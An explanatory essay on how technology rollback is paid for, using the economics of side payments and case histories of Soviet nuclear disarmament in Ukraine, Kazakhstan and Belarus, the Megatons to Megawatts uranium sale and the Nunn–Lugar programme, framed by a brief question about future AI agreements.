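# Paying for Technology Rollback: Side Payments and Cooperative Assistance from Nunn–Lugar to AI

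## Why giving up a technology often has to be paid for

Technology rollback means removing or giving up a technology or capability that is already in use. Governments have rolled back missiles, reactors, refrigerants, telecoms equipment and coal-fired power stations, and in many cases someone other than the holder paid. The United States funded the destruction of Soviet missiles and bombers through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Richer countries finance the Multilateral Fund, which helps factories in developing countries stop making or using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Whether states and companies could strike similar bargains over advanced AI is a newer question, and much of the evidence on it comes from these older bargains.

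People earn their living from a technology in use, unlike one still being designed. Getting them to give it up therefore often requires payment, even though a ban would seem cheaper.

### Who loses, and what they lose

When a technology is given up, its owners lose an asset before it has worn out. Workers lose wages and their towns lose tax revenue, while users go without heat, cooling or a phone network until something else supplies it. A state may lose a weapon that it counts on to deter a neighbour. Each of these losers usually has far more at stake than any one member of the public that gains, so they have good reason to organise. Inside a country they can lobby, sue, strike or vote a government out, and if that fails they can stockpile, smuggle or hide equipment. States can resist more simply, by refusing to join a treaty or by giving notice and leaving it, as Barrett (2000) points out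 in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*.

Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out but expensive if extended*, found that 43 countries had set a date for closing their coal power stations and 24 had public compensation for those who would lose by it, worth about $209 billion in all. Every country with both a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge had a compensation policy. Jessica Jewell, a co-author of the study, says in Crisis Response Journal's *The human cost* that opposing interests had often blocked coal closures and that money made them politically feasible. She may well be right, but we can't tell from a count of pledges how many governments would have made without the money. Twenty countries with small fleets and little or no mining had pledged to close their plants and planned no compensation,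 so a rollback that hurts few people can apparently happen without it.

Most of the money went to regions and companies rather than directly to workers. Excluding the partnerships through which rich countries support Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, Nacke and colleagues classify 65% of it as regional development, 23% as payments to mining and power companies, and 6% as unemployment benefits and retraining. Regional authorities can also spend their share on retraining, so workers probably get more than 6%. Still, the distribution of money seems to depend on the power to obstruct at least as much as on hardship.

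Three costs lie behind these claims, and real cases mix them in very different proportions:

- **Dismantling** is the cost of taking the thing apart and disposing of what is left. A surplus missile earns its owner nothing, yet cutting it up safely is expensive.
- **Lost value** is what the holder would have gained by keeping it. A power station halfway through its working life is mostly this.
- **Replacement** is the cost of something else that does the same job. A reactor that heats a town cannot close in winter until the town has another source of heat.

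All three appear in UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, which sets out the costs that can be funded under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. The list covers converting factories, retiring them early, building new plants of equal capacity and, where it is cost-effective, destroying the chemicals. A producer can claim for idle capacity only if no converted or new capacity replaces it, because otherwise the fund would pay for both the lost factory and its replacement.

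A household example illustrates the remaining terms. A coal stove in a terraced house sends smoke into the neighbours' homes. Removing it costs $300, and a heat pump that warms the same rooms costs $4,000. The household had planned to spend $1,500 on a new stove this year anyway, and the heat pump will save it $500 in fuel. Its *incremental cost*, the extra cost of complying after subtracting what it would have spent anyway and what it saves, is therefore $2,300. If the neighbours give the household that sum, perhaps with something extra for the trouble, so that it accepts a change it would otherwise refuse, they have made a *side payment*. If they buy the heat pump themselves, that is *paid substitution*, the funding of a replacement that does the same job. If a neighbour who is a builder carries the stove out, that is *cooperative assistance*, or help in kind with the removal. If the neighbours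 pay half when the stove leaves the house and half when someone has seen the sealed chimney, that is *conditionality*, which ties each payment to a step that somebody can check.

### The range of possible prices

The standard account of such bargains comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), in which the economist Ronald Coase argued that such harm runs both ways, since stopping the smoke spares one party and hurts the other. In one example, a farmer makes a $2 profit on land next to a rancher, whose cattle trample $3 worth of the crop and who must pay for the damage. The rancher gains by paying anything under $3 for the land to lie fallow, and the farmer gains by accepting anything over $2. Coase then changed the law in his example so that the rancher owed nothing. If bargaining costs nothing, the herd ends up the same size, but now the farmer pays the rancher to keep fewer cattle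 than he otherwise would. International rollback usually resembles this second case. A sovereign state that has accepted no obligation to give up a technology can keep it, so the payment comes from those who want it gone.

If a holder gains 30 from keeping a technology that costs others 80, any payment between 30 and 80 for giving it up leaves both sides better off. At a price of 40, the holder comes out 10 ahead and the others 40 ahead. The holder would refuse less than 30, and the others wouldn't pay more than 80, because each party must be at least as well off inside the agreement as outside it. Economists call this requirement the *participation constraint*. It sets the range but not the price within it, which Coase left to the shrewdness of the bargainers.

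The three costs change the lowest payment the holder will accept. If dismantling costs 10 and the holder has to bear it, that payment rises from 30 to 40. Replacement can reduce what the payers spend. Suppose 20 of the holder's 30 is the value of the electricity the technology produces, and the payers can supply the same electricity for 12. They then need to add only 10 in cash, so the deal costs them 22 instead of 30. Providing a substitute saves the payers money whenever they can produce it for less than it is worth to the holder.

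Coase recognized that the parties to a bargain have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side is keeping to it, and that the costs of doing so can exceed the gain. Barrett argues that states face a further obstacle, because Coase's result requires both clear rights and a third party to enforce the bargain, and no such enforcer stands above governments. A treaty therefore has to give its members reasons of their own to keep it.

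### Five payers instead of one

The example so far has treated "the others" as a single actor. In the next version, they are five countries that split the 80 equally, 16 each, and the holder has agreed to a price of 40. The table compares each country's position with having no deal.

| Countries that pay | Each payer's share | Each payer's net gain | Gain of each country that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
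| 5 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | –4, so the deal collapses | 0 |

A country that pays its fair share gains 8. If it stays out while the other four pay, it gains 16, because the technology disappears for everyone. So each country prefers that the others pay. At most two can free-ride, because once only three are paying, any of them that left would end the deal and be worse off. But the five still have to agree on which two don't pay, and the holder keeps the technology until they do.

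*Does It Pay to Play?* (Bayer and Urpelainen, 2013) reaches a similar result in a formal model where donors first decide whether to join a fund and the fund then bargains with the recipient. Donors tend to stay away even under the assumptions that a mutually beneficial deal exists and that bargaining never fails. Donors who suffer more from the harm are in a weaker bargaining position, so fewer of them join. Benefits that only contributors enjoy, such as export opportunities for their own firms, encourage donors to join.

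Their real-world case is Ecuador, which offered to leave about a fifth of its oil in the ground under the Yasuní National Park in return for $3.6 billion. Germany and Spain committed to earmark $70 million in 2009, when the annual target was $350 million. By October 2013 the scheme had failed and Ecuador's parliament had approved drilling. Free-riding is a plausible explanation for the failure, though donors may also have doubted that a later government would leave the oil in the ground.

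Side payments do not eliminate the problem of cooperation. Barrett argues that in the case of the Montreal Protocol, they shifted the difficulty from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries.

### How a payment can fail

Even a single willing payer can waste its money, most simply by overpaying. Only the holder knows that the technology is worth 30 to it, and it has an incentive to claim 60. Payers who believe the claim will pay too much, but those who discount every claim may offer too little to a truthful holder and lose a good deal. UNEP's list addresses this problem by calling for the most cost-effective option, close scrutiny of each item for double counting, and attention to whatever the recipient saves by the change. This kind of audit works well for machinery with a market price but much less well for the value of a weapon to its owner.

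A holder may also take the money and keep the capability by hiding some of the equipment or rebuilding it later. Payers usually guard against this with inspections and conditional payments. These measures work best for large physical objects, such as a plant's chimney, because the payer can observe their demolition. It is much harder to verify that engineers no longer know how to build the plant.

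*Fungibility*, where aid for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another, is harder to see. Suppose a government had budgeted 10 to scrap old missiles and a foreign donor then gives it 10 for the same job. The donor's money is spent as intended, with receipts to prove it, but the government can now spend its own 10 on new missiles. Sending contractors and cutting tools instead of cash prevents theft but still frees the government's 10. The remedy is to pay only the incremental cost, which excludes what the recipient would have spent anyway, as far as anyone can find that out.

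A *perverse incentive* is a payment that rewards creating or prolonging the thing it was meant to end. Coase saw that a rancher might enlarge his herd so that the farmer would pay more to have it reduced. He treated this as a manoeuvre before the agreement that would not affect the long-run outcome. That is reassuring only if there is a single, final agreement. If new holders can appear or old ones can restart, the payer may face the same demand again. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2011) models a foreign buyer who would like to pay a forest owner not to log. The owner has extra reason to invest in making logging more profitable, because this makes the buyer more likely to pay. Nacke and colleagues raise the same worry about coal, where governments and companies that expect compensation may keep building. One defence is a cut-off date after which new capacity earns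 no compensation. UNEP's list provides for such dates in claims for retired factories.

### Who moves first

If the payers hand over the full price of 40 at the start, a holder who keeps the technology ends up with 70, the payment plus the 30 from keeping it, while one who gives it up has only 40. If the holder dismantles first, the payers already have what they wanted and can save 40 by not paying. A deal that benefits both sides may therefore never begin if neither trusts the other and no court can enforce it.

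Paying in instalments reduces the risk. If the work is divided into four equal steps and the payers pay 10 after each, the holder gives up 7.5 of value before each payment. It therefore loses at most 7.5 if the payers break their promise, and the payers never pay for work they have not seen. The payers still have less reason to make the last payment, because they have no future cooperation to protect, but they can deposit the money beforehand with a third party both sides trust. Some technologies are also hard to divide into steps of equal value. Half a reactor produces nothing, and the last ten warheads may matter more to their owner than the first hundred.

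Timing causes another problem when the harm has not yet happened. In Harstad's model, the buyer is content as long as the forest stands, and so is in no hurry to pay. The owner will wait if payment seems likely, but the more willing the owner is to wait, the less reason the buyer has to pay. So the owner logs at some positive rate even though both would prefer a sale, and adding more interested buyers makes the logging faster. Harstad illustrates this with the Roman legend of a woman who offered King Tarquinius nine books of prophecy. He refused her price until she had burned six, then paid the original price for the remaining three. The result depends on the seller naming the price. If there is only one buyer, who has some bargaining power, and there is no cost of making contact, the sale goes through.

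Paying for restraint year by year does not end the delay, because the same incentive to wait returns each year. Harstad finds annual payments the better arrangement mainly when the threatened asset is worth little more to the buyer than to its owner and would be expensive for a foreign buyer to guard.

### Threats alongside payment

The participation constraint depends on how the holder would fare outside the agreement as well as inside it, so payers can also make refusal worse. If refusing would bring trade losses of 15, keeping the technology would be worth only 15 to the holder, and the lowest payment it would accept would fall from 30 to 15. A threatened loss of more than 30 would in principle make payment unnecessary. Threats also seem less expensive than rewards because, as De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci observe in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, nobody means to carry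 them out, whereas a promised reward must be paid when it works.

A threat to restrict trade may not be credible, because restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, and a holder who expects those countries to back down will ignore the threat. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with outsiders was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty, which gave them their own reason to act. Once enough countries have joined, the rest prefer to join too, but getting enough of them to join at the start remains a problem. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that tying trade to supplying a global public good produces, at best, this kind of coordination game.

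Payment also affects whether others accept the threat of punishment as fair. Punishing holders who never had much interest in the goal looks like bullying. Barrett argues that because the Montreal Protocol's members covered developing countries' compliance costs, they could justify threatening those that still refused.

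## Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus: what was exchanged for Soviet nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four countries. Russia had most of them, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had the rest. By the end of 1996 all three had given theirs up in exchange for some mixture of money, promises and relief from pressure, with Ukraine holding out longest and receiving the most.

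### What the three countries held

Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, counts 176 long-range missiles in Ukraine, able to carry 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers with nuclear cruise missiles. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads in all, more than Britain, France and China combined, and some 2,500 tactical warheads, which are meant for shorter ranges. Kazakhstan had 104 of the heaviest Soviet missiles and about 40 bombers, and Belarus had 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each. Pifer worked on the American side of the negotiations, so he knows the detail very well, but he wrote before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, when the outcome still looked like a clear success.

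Ukraine had warheads in its silos but no agreed way to launch them alone. In December 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, passed the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president. The missile crews in Ukraine came under Ukrainian command during 1992, and according to both governments a launch then needed orders from both Moscow and the Ukrainian president, which gave Ukraine a veto. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to launch without Moscow's orders, though they considered Russian warnings about this overstated.

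In autumn 1993, however, the same officials learned from an offhand conversation that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the bunkers that held spare missile warheads and cruise missile warheads. Russian commanders seemed fairly relaxed about it. They had served alongside the Ukrainian officers and had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

Shortly after independence, officers of the rocket army in Ukraine spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials working out what an independent nuclear force would require. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests. It would need a supply of tritium, which boosts a warhead's yield and decays over time. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before 2000. The necessary infrastructure would cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions. The officials found the task daunting,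 but the government never mentioned the review in public. Pifer suggests that disclosing it could have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position. Without that information, the other side could overestimate how much the arsenal was worth to Ukraine.

### What each side wanted

Russia and the United States both wanted Russia to be the only nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union, although some officials in George H. W. Bush's administration thought a nuclear Ukraine might be a useful hedge against Moscow. Secretary of State James Baker disagreed, and nobody in the government challenged him. Washington also had two treaties at stake. The 1991 START I treaty would cut American and Soviet strategic arsenals, but Russia refused to bring it into force until Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. The NPT was due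 for renewal in 1995.

Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, had declared in 1990 that the country would be free of nuclear weapons, largely because of the Chornobyl reactor disaster four years earlier. But Kyiv did not mean to hand the arsenal over for nothing. It wanted:

- something to stand in for the protection that the weapons might offer
- payment for the highly enriched uranium (HEU) inside the warheads, which power stations could use once someone had diluted it
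- money for scrapping missiles and silos while its economy was collapsing
- a say in how and where the scrapping happened

These demands cover all three burdens of rollback: the lost value of the uranium, the cost of dismantling the silos, and Ukraine's need for another source of security.

The parties also disagreed about who owned the weapons, whereas Coase's bargains start from a known right. Ukraine claimed the warheads as a successor to the Soviet Union. Russia replied that they had never been Ukraine's, and that a country which owned nuclear weapons could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, even if it was getting rid of them. The negotiators eventually got around this dispute by dividing up the property. Russia accepted that the missiles, silos and bombers were in practice Ukrainian, which meant that Russia would not have to pay for scrapping them. Washington avoided the question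 of who owned the warheads but insisted that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the uranium in them, which was enough to justify payment.

### From Lisbon to a failed deal

The tactical warheads left first, and Ukraine received nothing for them at the time. Leonid Kravchuk, its president, halted the shipments in March 1992 because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons. They resumed within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling. In May Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half the warheads had gone, but a day later he said that all had gone except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Either his defence ministry had not told him, or Russia had not told the ministry. Ukraine spent the next two years seeking payment for the tactical warheads, with only the remaining strategic warheads as leverage.

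On 23 May 1992 the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed the Lisbon Protocol. It made the four post-Soviet states parties to START I and committed Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to joining the NPT "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter to Bush, Kravchuk promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons in Ukraine within seven years. A senior Ukrainian diplomat later said that after Lisbon only the terms were in question, but Washington and Moscow still doubted that Ukraine would give up the weapons. In July 1993 the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that claimed ownership of them, and Kravchuk asserted that Ukraine would keep its 46 newest missiles.

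Russian and Ukrainian negotiators had meanwhile worked out most of a deal. Ukraine would send the strategic warheads to Russia. Russia would remove the HEU, dilute it to the low-enriched uranium (LEU) ordinarily used in power reactors, and send back fuel rods of equivalent value, minus the cost of conversion. Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced the deal at Massandra in Crimea in September 1993, and it collapsed almost at once. Critics in Kyiv complained that Kravchuk had given up too much for too little, and the two governments accused each other over whether Ukraine had agreed to transfer "all" the weapons or only some. In November the Rada ratified START I, but on conditions that would have required Ukraine to eliminate only 36 percent of its launchers and 42 percent of its warheads.

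### The Trilateral Statement

After Massandra the United States stopped leaving the matter to Moscow and Kyiv. It had a new source of money in the Nunn–Lugar programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* recounts that the programme began in November 1991, when Congress authorised $400 million to help destroy Soviet weapons. Washington had at first refused to give Ukraine any of the money until the Rada ratified the Lisbon Protocol, but in June 1993 it offered to release the aid once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. The new condition was easier for Kyiv to meet, because soldiers could carry it out without a parliamentary vote, and probably also better, because it concerned the weapons themselves.

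By the evening of 4 January 1994, after two days of talks in Washington, the three delegations had settled everything except two points. Ukraine was willing to finish the transfer by 1 June 1996 but did not want the Rada to know how early that was. It also insisted on compensation for the tactical warheads. Russia would agree to write off Ukrainian debt for them, but only in private, because other former Soviet republics had also given up tactical weapons and might ask for the same. American officials proposed putting both promises in confidential letters between the presidents. Kravchuk had second thoughts when Bill Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January, and Clinton told him that backing out could seriously damage relations with the United States. The three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow two days later.

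| What Ukraine received | From whom | Amount | Timing or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel for the uranium in strategic warheads | Russia | Fuel rods containing 100 tonnes of LEU in the first ten months, then more | Alongside the warhead shipments |
| Debt relief for the uranium in tactical warheads | Russia | $400–520 million | Promised privately; the two governments fixed the range in February 1994 |
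| Help with scrapping missiles, silos and bombers | United States | At least $175 million | Available once Ukraine began removing warheads |
| Security assurances | United States, Russia, Britain | No cash value | After Ukraine joined the NPT and START I took effect |

American commitments of dismantling aid to Ukraine had grown to almost $400 million by April 1996, according to a White House fact sheet from that June, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994). Ukraine also owed Russia between $1.5 billion and $2 billion for gas in 1993, but Strobe Talbott, the American official who suggested writing off the debt, argued that Moscow had little prospect of collecting it. The debt relief therefore probably cost Russia less than its face value. For the same reason, a payment of this kind may be worth less than its face value to the debtor.

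An annex to the statement paired the first 100 tonnes of LEU with the transfer of at least 200 warheads, both within ten months, or up to half a tonne of fuel per warhead. Russian and Ukrainian officials then agreed monthly schedules for both flows, so neither side had to trust the other with more than a fraction of the total. Russia also let Ukrainian experts monitor the dismantling. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994. Ukraine complained that the fuel was slow to start, but it began to arrive by April, and later delays were short. In May 1996 a disagreement over the debt write-off threatened to delay the final warheads, but the two governments resolved it in time for the last two trains to leave on 31 May. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001.

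### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine had asked for security guarantees, and in July 1993 it proposed a treaty, which the United States refused. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted to submit a treaty to the Senate, and Baker had worried that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same promise. His officials instead collected commitments that the United States had already made to others and restated them for Ukraine. They also insisted on the word "assurance", because "guarantee" suggested an obligation like the one the United States has to its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian each use a single word for both, so American officials stated for the negotiating record that the word in the Ukrainian and Russian texts had the weaker English meaning. The other two delegations confirmed this.

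The United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine on 5 December 1994. The three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to threaten or use force against it or coerce it economically. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it, except in response to an attack it made together with a nuclear-armed state. They would seek action from the UN Security Council if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. They agreed to consult if anyone questioned whether a party was keeping these commitments, but they did not promise to defend Ukraine.

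The question of ownership came up again and nearly stopped the ceremony. The Rada had voted 301 to 8 in November to join the NPT, but its resolution also described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Russia would not accept that description, and officials worked until hours before the signing on a diplomatic note in which Ukraine's government stated that it was joining as a non-nuclear state.

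### Selling warheads to power stations

Ukraine's fuel came from Russia, and the Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy had no spare cash to make and ship it. The money came from a larger deal, often called "Megatons to Megawatts", in which the United States agreed in February 1993 to buy the uranium from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons HEU over 20 years. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* describes that much HEU as enough for more than 20,000 nuclear weapons.

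*Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004) explains how Russia turned weapons uranium into reactor fuel. Timbie was a State Department adviser who also helped draft Ukraine's security assurances. Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel is 4 to 5 percent. Each year Russia mixed 30 tonnes of highly enriched uranium with 885 tonnes of barely enriched uranium and shipped the resulting 915 tonnes of fuel to the United States. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which was state-owned until the government sold it to investors in 1998, bought the fuel and resold it to power companies at a higher average price than it had paid. By the early 2000s, uranium from Russian warheads supplied about 45 percent of American reactor fuel and generated a tenth of the country's electricity.

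Electricity customers therefore covered most of the cost, with money they would otherwise have spent on fuel from elsewhere. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, gives the expected value to Russia as about $12 billion. That was far more than any disarmament budget of the period, and the Nunn–Lugar programme had started at $400 million a year.

The arrangement also gave Washington leverage over Russia in the Ukrainian negotiations. Washington refused to let USEC sign the purchase contract until Russia had agreed how to compensate Ukraine, and the company signed on the same day as the three presidents. Under the annex, the United States advanced Russia $60 million against future sales, to pay for transporting warheads and making Ukraine's fuel. Timbie gives the advance as $160 million, which may include later sums. American taxpayers were in effect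 lending the first instalment of Ukraine's compensation. Russia repaid the advance in LEU, which American power companies bought as fuel.

### Where the sale nearly broke down

The arrangement largely, but not entirely, paid for itself. Russia used about 4 million units of enrichment work each year to make the material for dilution, and got fuel containing 5.5 million. Timbie says this is an inefficient way to make reactor fuel and makes sense only as a way of getting rid of HEU. The US government also had to spend public money because of a quirk in how the fuel market works.

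Power companies usually buy natural uranium from a mining company and pay an enrichment company to process it. When USEC filled an order with Russian fuel, the customer's natural uranium still arrived, and USEC had no use for it. USEC paid Russia promptly for the enrichment, which was about two-thirds of the fuel's value. To earn the remaining third, Russia needed to sell the leftover natural uranium. But American uranium producers and enrichment workers had brought an anti-dumping case in 1991, and the settlement shut Russian natural uranium out of the market while prices stayed low.

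Russia was therefore delivering fuel and receiving two-thirds of the price. It stopped shipments for much of 1997 and again from late 1998. According to the Arms Control Association, Yeltsin told Clinton at their September summit that he was about to announce the end of the deal. Public money and much official time saved it. Congress provided $325 million to buy the leftover uranium from 1997 and 1998, and the Department of Energy promised to keep part of its own stocks off the market for ten years. Agreements in March 1999 gave three Western companies options on most of the later uranium and allowed Russia to take back whatever they did not buy.

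The buyer, USEC, also caused trouble, because cheap Russian fuel competed with its own enrichment plants. In 1996 Russia offered to supply fuel from 18 tonnes of HEU, but USEC would take only 12 because it feared for its profits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*. The conflict worsened after privatisation. USEC had agreed to pay Russia a price that rose with inflation until the end of 2001, but by 1999 the market price was falling. USEC asked the government for $200 million and considered resigning as the American buyer. The government responded by interviewing possible replacements, and USEC's board voted that December to stay. The price dispute ended only in 2002, with a formula that tied payments to a three-year average of market prices, with adjustments so that Russia would receive at least $7.5 billion for enrichment by 2013.

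A commercial buyer also has no particular reason to care whether its fuel came from a warhead. In 2000 USEC wanted to buy a small amount of newly made Russian fuel as well, and the American government objected because the purchase would not have reduced Russia's stock of HEU. American inspectors could visit the Russian plants and measure the uranium as it flowed through the pipes for dilution. But as GAO pointed out, they had no access to the places where Russia took the warheads apart, so they could not be sure that the HEU came from weapons. This matters less than it might seem, because diluting HEU reduces the stockpile whether or not it came from weapons.

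Even so, the sale was completed. According to an oral history from Columbia University (2026), it ran from 1993 to 2013 and covered all 500 tonnes.

### Kazakhstan and Belarus

Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed much sooner than Ukraine and with less argument. START I required Moscow to halve its force of 308 heavy missiles, so eliminating the 104 silos in Kazakhstan accounted for much of a cut that was already required. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's president, adopted Ukraine's position for a few months in early 1992 and then returned to his original preference for giving the weapons up. All 40 bombers had moved to Russia by the end of 1994. That year the United States also bought outright a separate stock of HEU from Kazakhstan, none of it in warheads, and flew it out of the country in an operation known as Project Sapphire.

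Belarus joined the NPT in 1993 and had sent 45 of its 81 missiles to Russia by the end of 1994. The rest soon followed, although Alexander Lukashenko, who became president that year, talked for a while about keeping them. The United States later ended its dismantlement aid because of the Belarusian government's human rights record. By then the missiles were gone, and Belarus had nothing comparable left to bargain with.

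The Trilateral Statement also promised Kazakhstan and Belarus compensation for the uranium in their warheads. It is hard to say whether either would have got that promise without Ukraine's resistance.

### Why Ukraine agreed

Ukraine received a modest sum for the world's third-biggest arsenal. At the prices the United States was paying Russia a decade later, 100 tonnes of LEU would have been worth about $75 million. If Ukraine had received fuel for every strategic warhead at the rate in the annex, that fuel would have been worth roughly $700 million. Debt relief and dismantling aid bring the total to around $1.5 billion. This is a rough estimate, but Ukraine's own officials thought a working nuclear force would cost billions at the least. In that sense Ukraine was selling a liability, and keeping the weapons purely because the offer was too low would have been a strange choice.

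The timing also counts against money as the main explanation. The fuel-for-warheads exchange was already on offer at Massandra in September 1993, but it collapsed within days. Between then and January, the Americans joined the talks, the promise of debt relief for the tactical warheads took shape, and Warren Christopher, Clinton's secretary of state, visited Kyiv to outline a relationship that went beyond nuclear weapons. Pifer thinks this visit mattered a great deal. For two years Washington had talked to Ukraine about little except warheads, which gave Kyiv good reason to fear that the Americans would lose interest once the warheads were gone. He adds that this fixation may have made some Ukrainians see the weapons as more valuable bargaining chips. Money still mattered, though, because Ukrainian negotiators refused any deal without compensation for the tactical warheads.

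Other accounts put more weight on pressure. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* quotes Kravchuk complaining to Georgia's leader in April 1993 that Moscow and Washington were both "twisting my arms painfully", and that the Americans were the worse of the two. Pifer acknowledges that the American approach carried an implicit threat of a lasting divide between Ukraine and the West, and Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* includes escape from the pariah status of North Korea and Iran among Ukraine's gains. The prospect of isolation lowered the payment that Ukraine would accept.

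Recognition is harder to value, but it came up throughout the negotiations. Ukraine fought for equal standing in the Lisbon Protocol, which, according to Pifer, remains the only legal document in which Moscow accepted it as a successor to the Soviet Union. Kyiv later printed the Budapest Memorandum in its collection of international treaties. Moscow's signature had some value to Ukraine because Russia, its largest neighbour, had not fully accepted Ukraine's existence as a state.

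The most plausible reading is that Ukraine gave up the weapons because of the cost of keeping them and the fear of isolation, and that money and recognition determined when it did so. The government knew the arsenal was deteriorating, but it needed approval from a parliament whose members mostly did not know this. Fuel, debt relief and a document signed by three nuclear powers gave Kravchuk and his successor, Leonid Kuchma, concrete benefits to present to parliament.

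### The assurances after 2014

Russia had promised in Budapest to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but it annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN on 2 October 2014, almost twenty years after signing it, according to the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994). During the 2022 invasion, people again debated the bargain in public. Snopes published *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022) in response to readers who had seen posts recalling that Ukraine had exchanged its arsenal for security.

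Ukraine received the fuel and the United States paid for dismantling, but Russia broke the most important promise, its assurance that it would not attack Ukraine. The structure of the deal helps explain why. Russia delivered fuel and Ukraine shipped warheads in matching instalments, so Ukraine could have stopped the next train if Russia had missed a fuel delivery. The security assurances had to hold indefinitely, but Ukraine had nothing left to withhold after the last train. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking them, and no third party held a deposit that Russia would forfeit by invading.

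Going by the text, the United States and Britain seem to have kept their word. They had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to fight for them, and only Russia broke the agreement. Kyiv also seems to have known what it was signing, since it had asked for a treaty and the Americans had refused. This is not a complete defense, though. OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* notes that the Rada made joining the NPT conditional on security guarantees in an international legal document. Ukrainian legislators and the public then read a memorandum whose Ukrainian text used the word for "guarantee", while the explanation that it meant something weaker was in the negotiating record.

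Others reply that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent to give up. It lacked a test site, new warheads and sole control over launches, so it would have had to build a nuclear force largely from scratch, at great expense and against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. Most of what it held in 1991 would have expired long before 2014. This is a strong objection to the idea that Ukraine could have kept its weapons and been safe, but a less convincing defence of the terms it accepted. Pifer argued in 2011 that the weapons offered "little or no real benefits", partly because few people in the 1990s expected a major war between Russia and Ukraine. That expectation was wrong, and it affected what everyone thought the assurances needed to contain. A government that had taken the danger more seriously might still have given up the warheads, but it would have had reason to hold out for a firmer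 commitment than the ones Baker's officials had found in existing documents. It is doubtful that any American administration would have offered one.

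## Paying for demolition inside Russia: the Nunn–Lugar programme

Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up every nuclear weapon on their soil. Russia had agreed only to shrink its nuclear force, so the United States paid mainly to demolish what Russia had promised to retire and to guard the rest. The Nunn–Lugar programme was slow to start, and two of its large projects cost almost $200 million and destroyed nothing, even though demolition ought to be the easiest kind of rollback to pay for. A surplus missile has little value to compensate for and needs no replacement, so the only cost should be that of dismantling it.

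### The 1991 law and its conditions

Congress passed the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* after Mikhail Gorbachev asked for Western help dismantling nuclear weapons. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, attached it to a bill on conventional forces in Europe, and the Senate approved it by 86 to 8. The act allowed the Pentagon to use $400 million from its existing budget to destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons, to move and guard them in the meantime, and to prevent their spread.

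The programme's few opponents considered it foreign aid that the defence budget should not pay for. Joseph Biden, then a senator, replied that Americans would be "assisting ourselves". The Congressional Research Service also records an objection, which persisted for the next twenty years, that Moscow might spend less of its own money on scrapping old weapons and more on building new ones.

Congress tried to deal with this fungibility problem by attaching conditions. Before any aid could flow, the President had to certify that the recipient was committed to a list of undertakings, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Demilitarization of Former Soviet Union* and in *Section 5911*, a provision from October 1992:

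- investing substantially in the destruction of weapons that a treaty obliged it to destroy
- forgoing military modernisation beyond "legitimate defense requirements", and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it had destroyed
- keeping material from dismantled warheads out of new ones
- helping the United States to verify the destruction
- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities

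The conditions on investment and modernisation directly addressed the fungibility problem, but they were hard to enforce. The President certified that a country was committed to meeting them rather than that it had met them, and governments can argue for years about what a legitimate defence requires. The penalty was also crude, because failure on one condition could hold up work in other areas, including work that Washington badly wanted done. Russia lost its certification in 2002, partly because American officials doubted its declaration of chemical weapons. Congress soon gave the President power to waive the conditions for a plant to destroy chemical weapons, and it kept extending that power through 2011.

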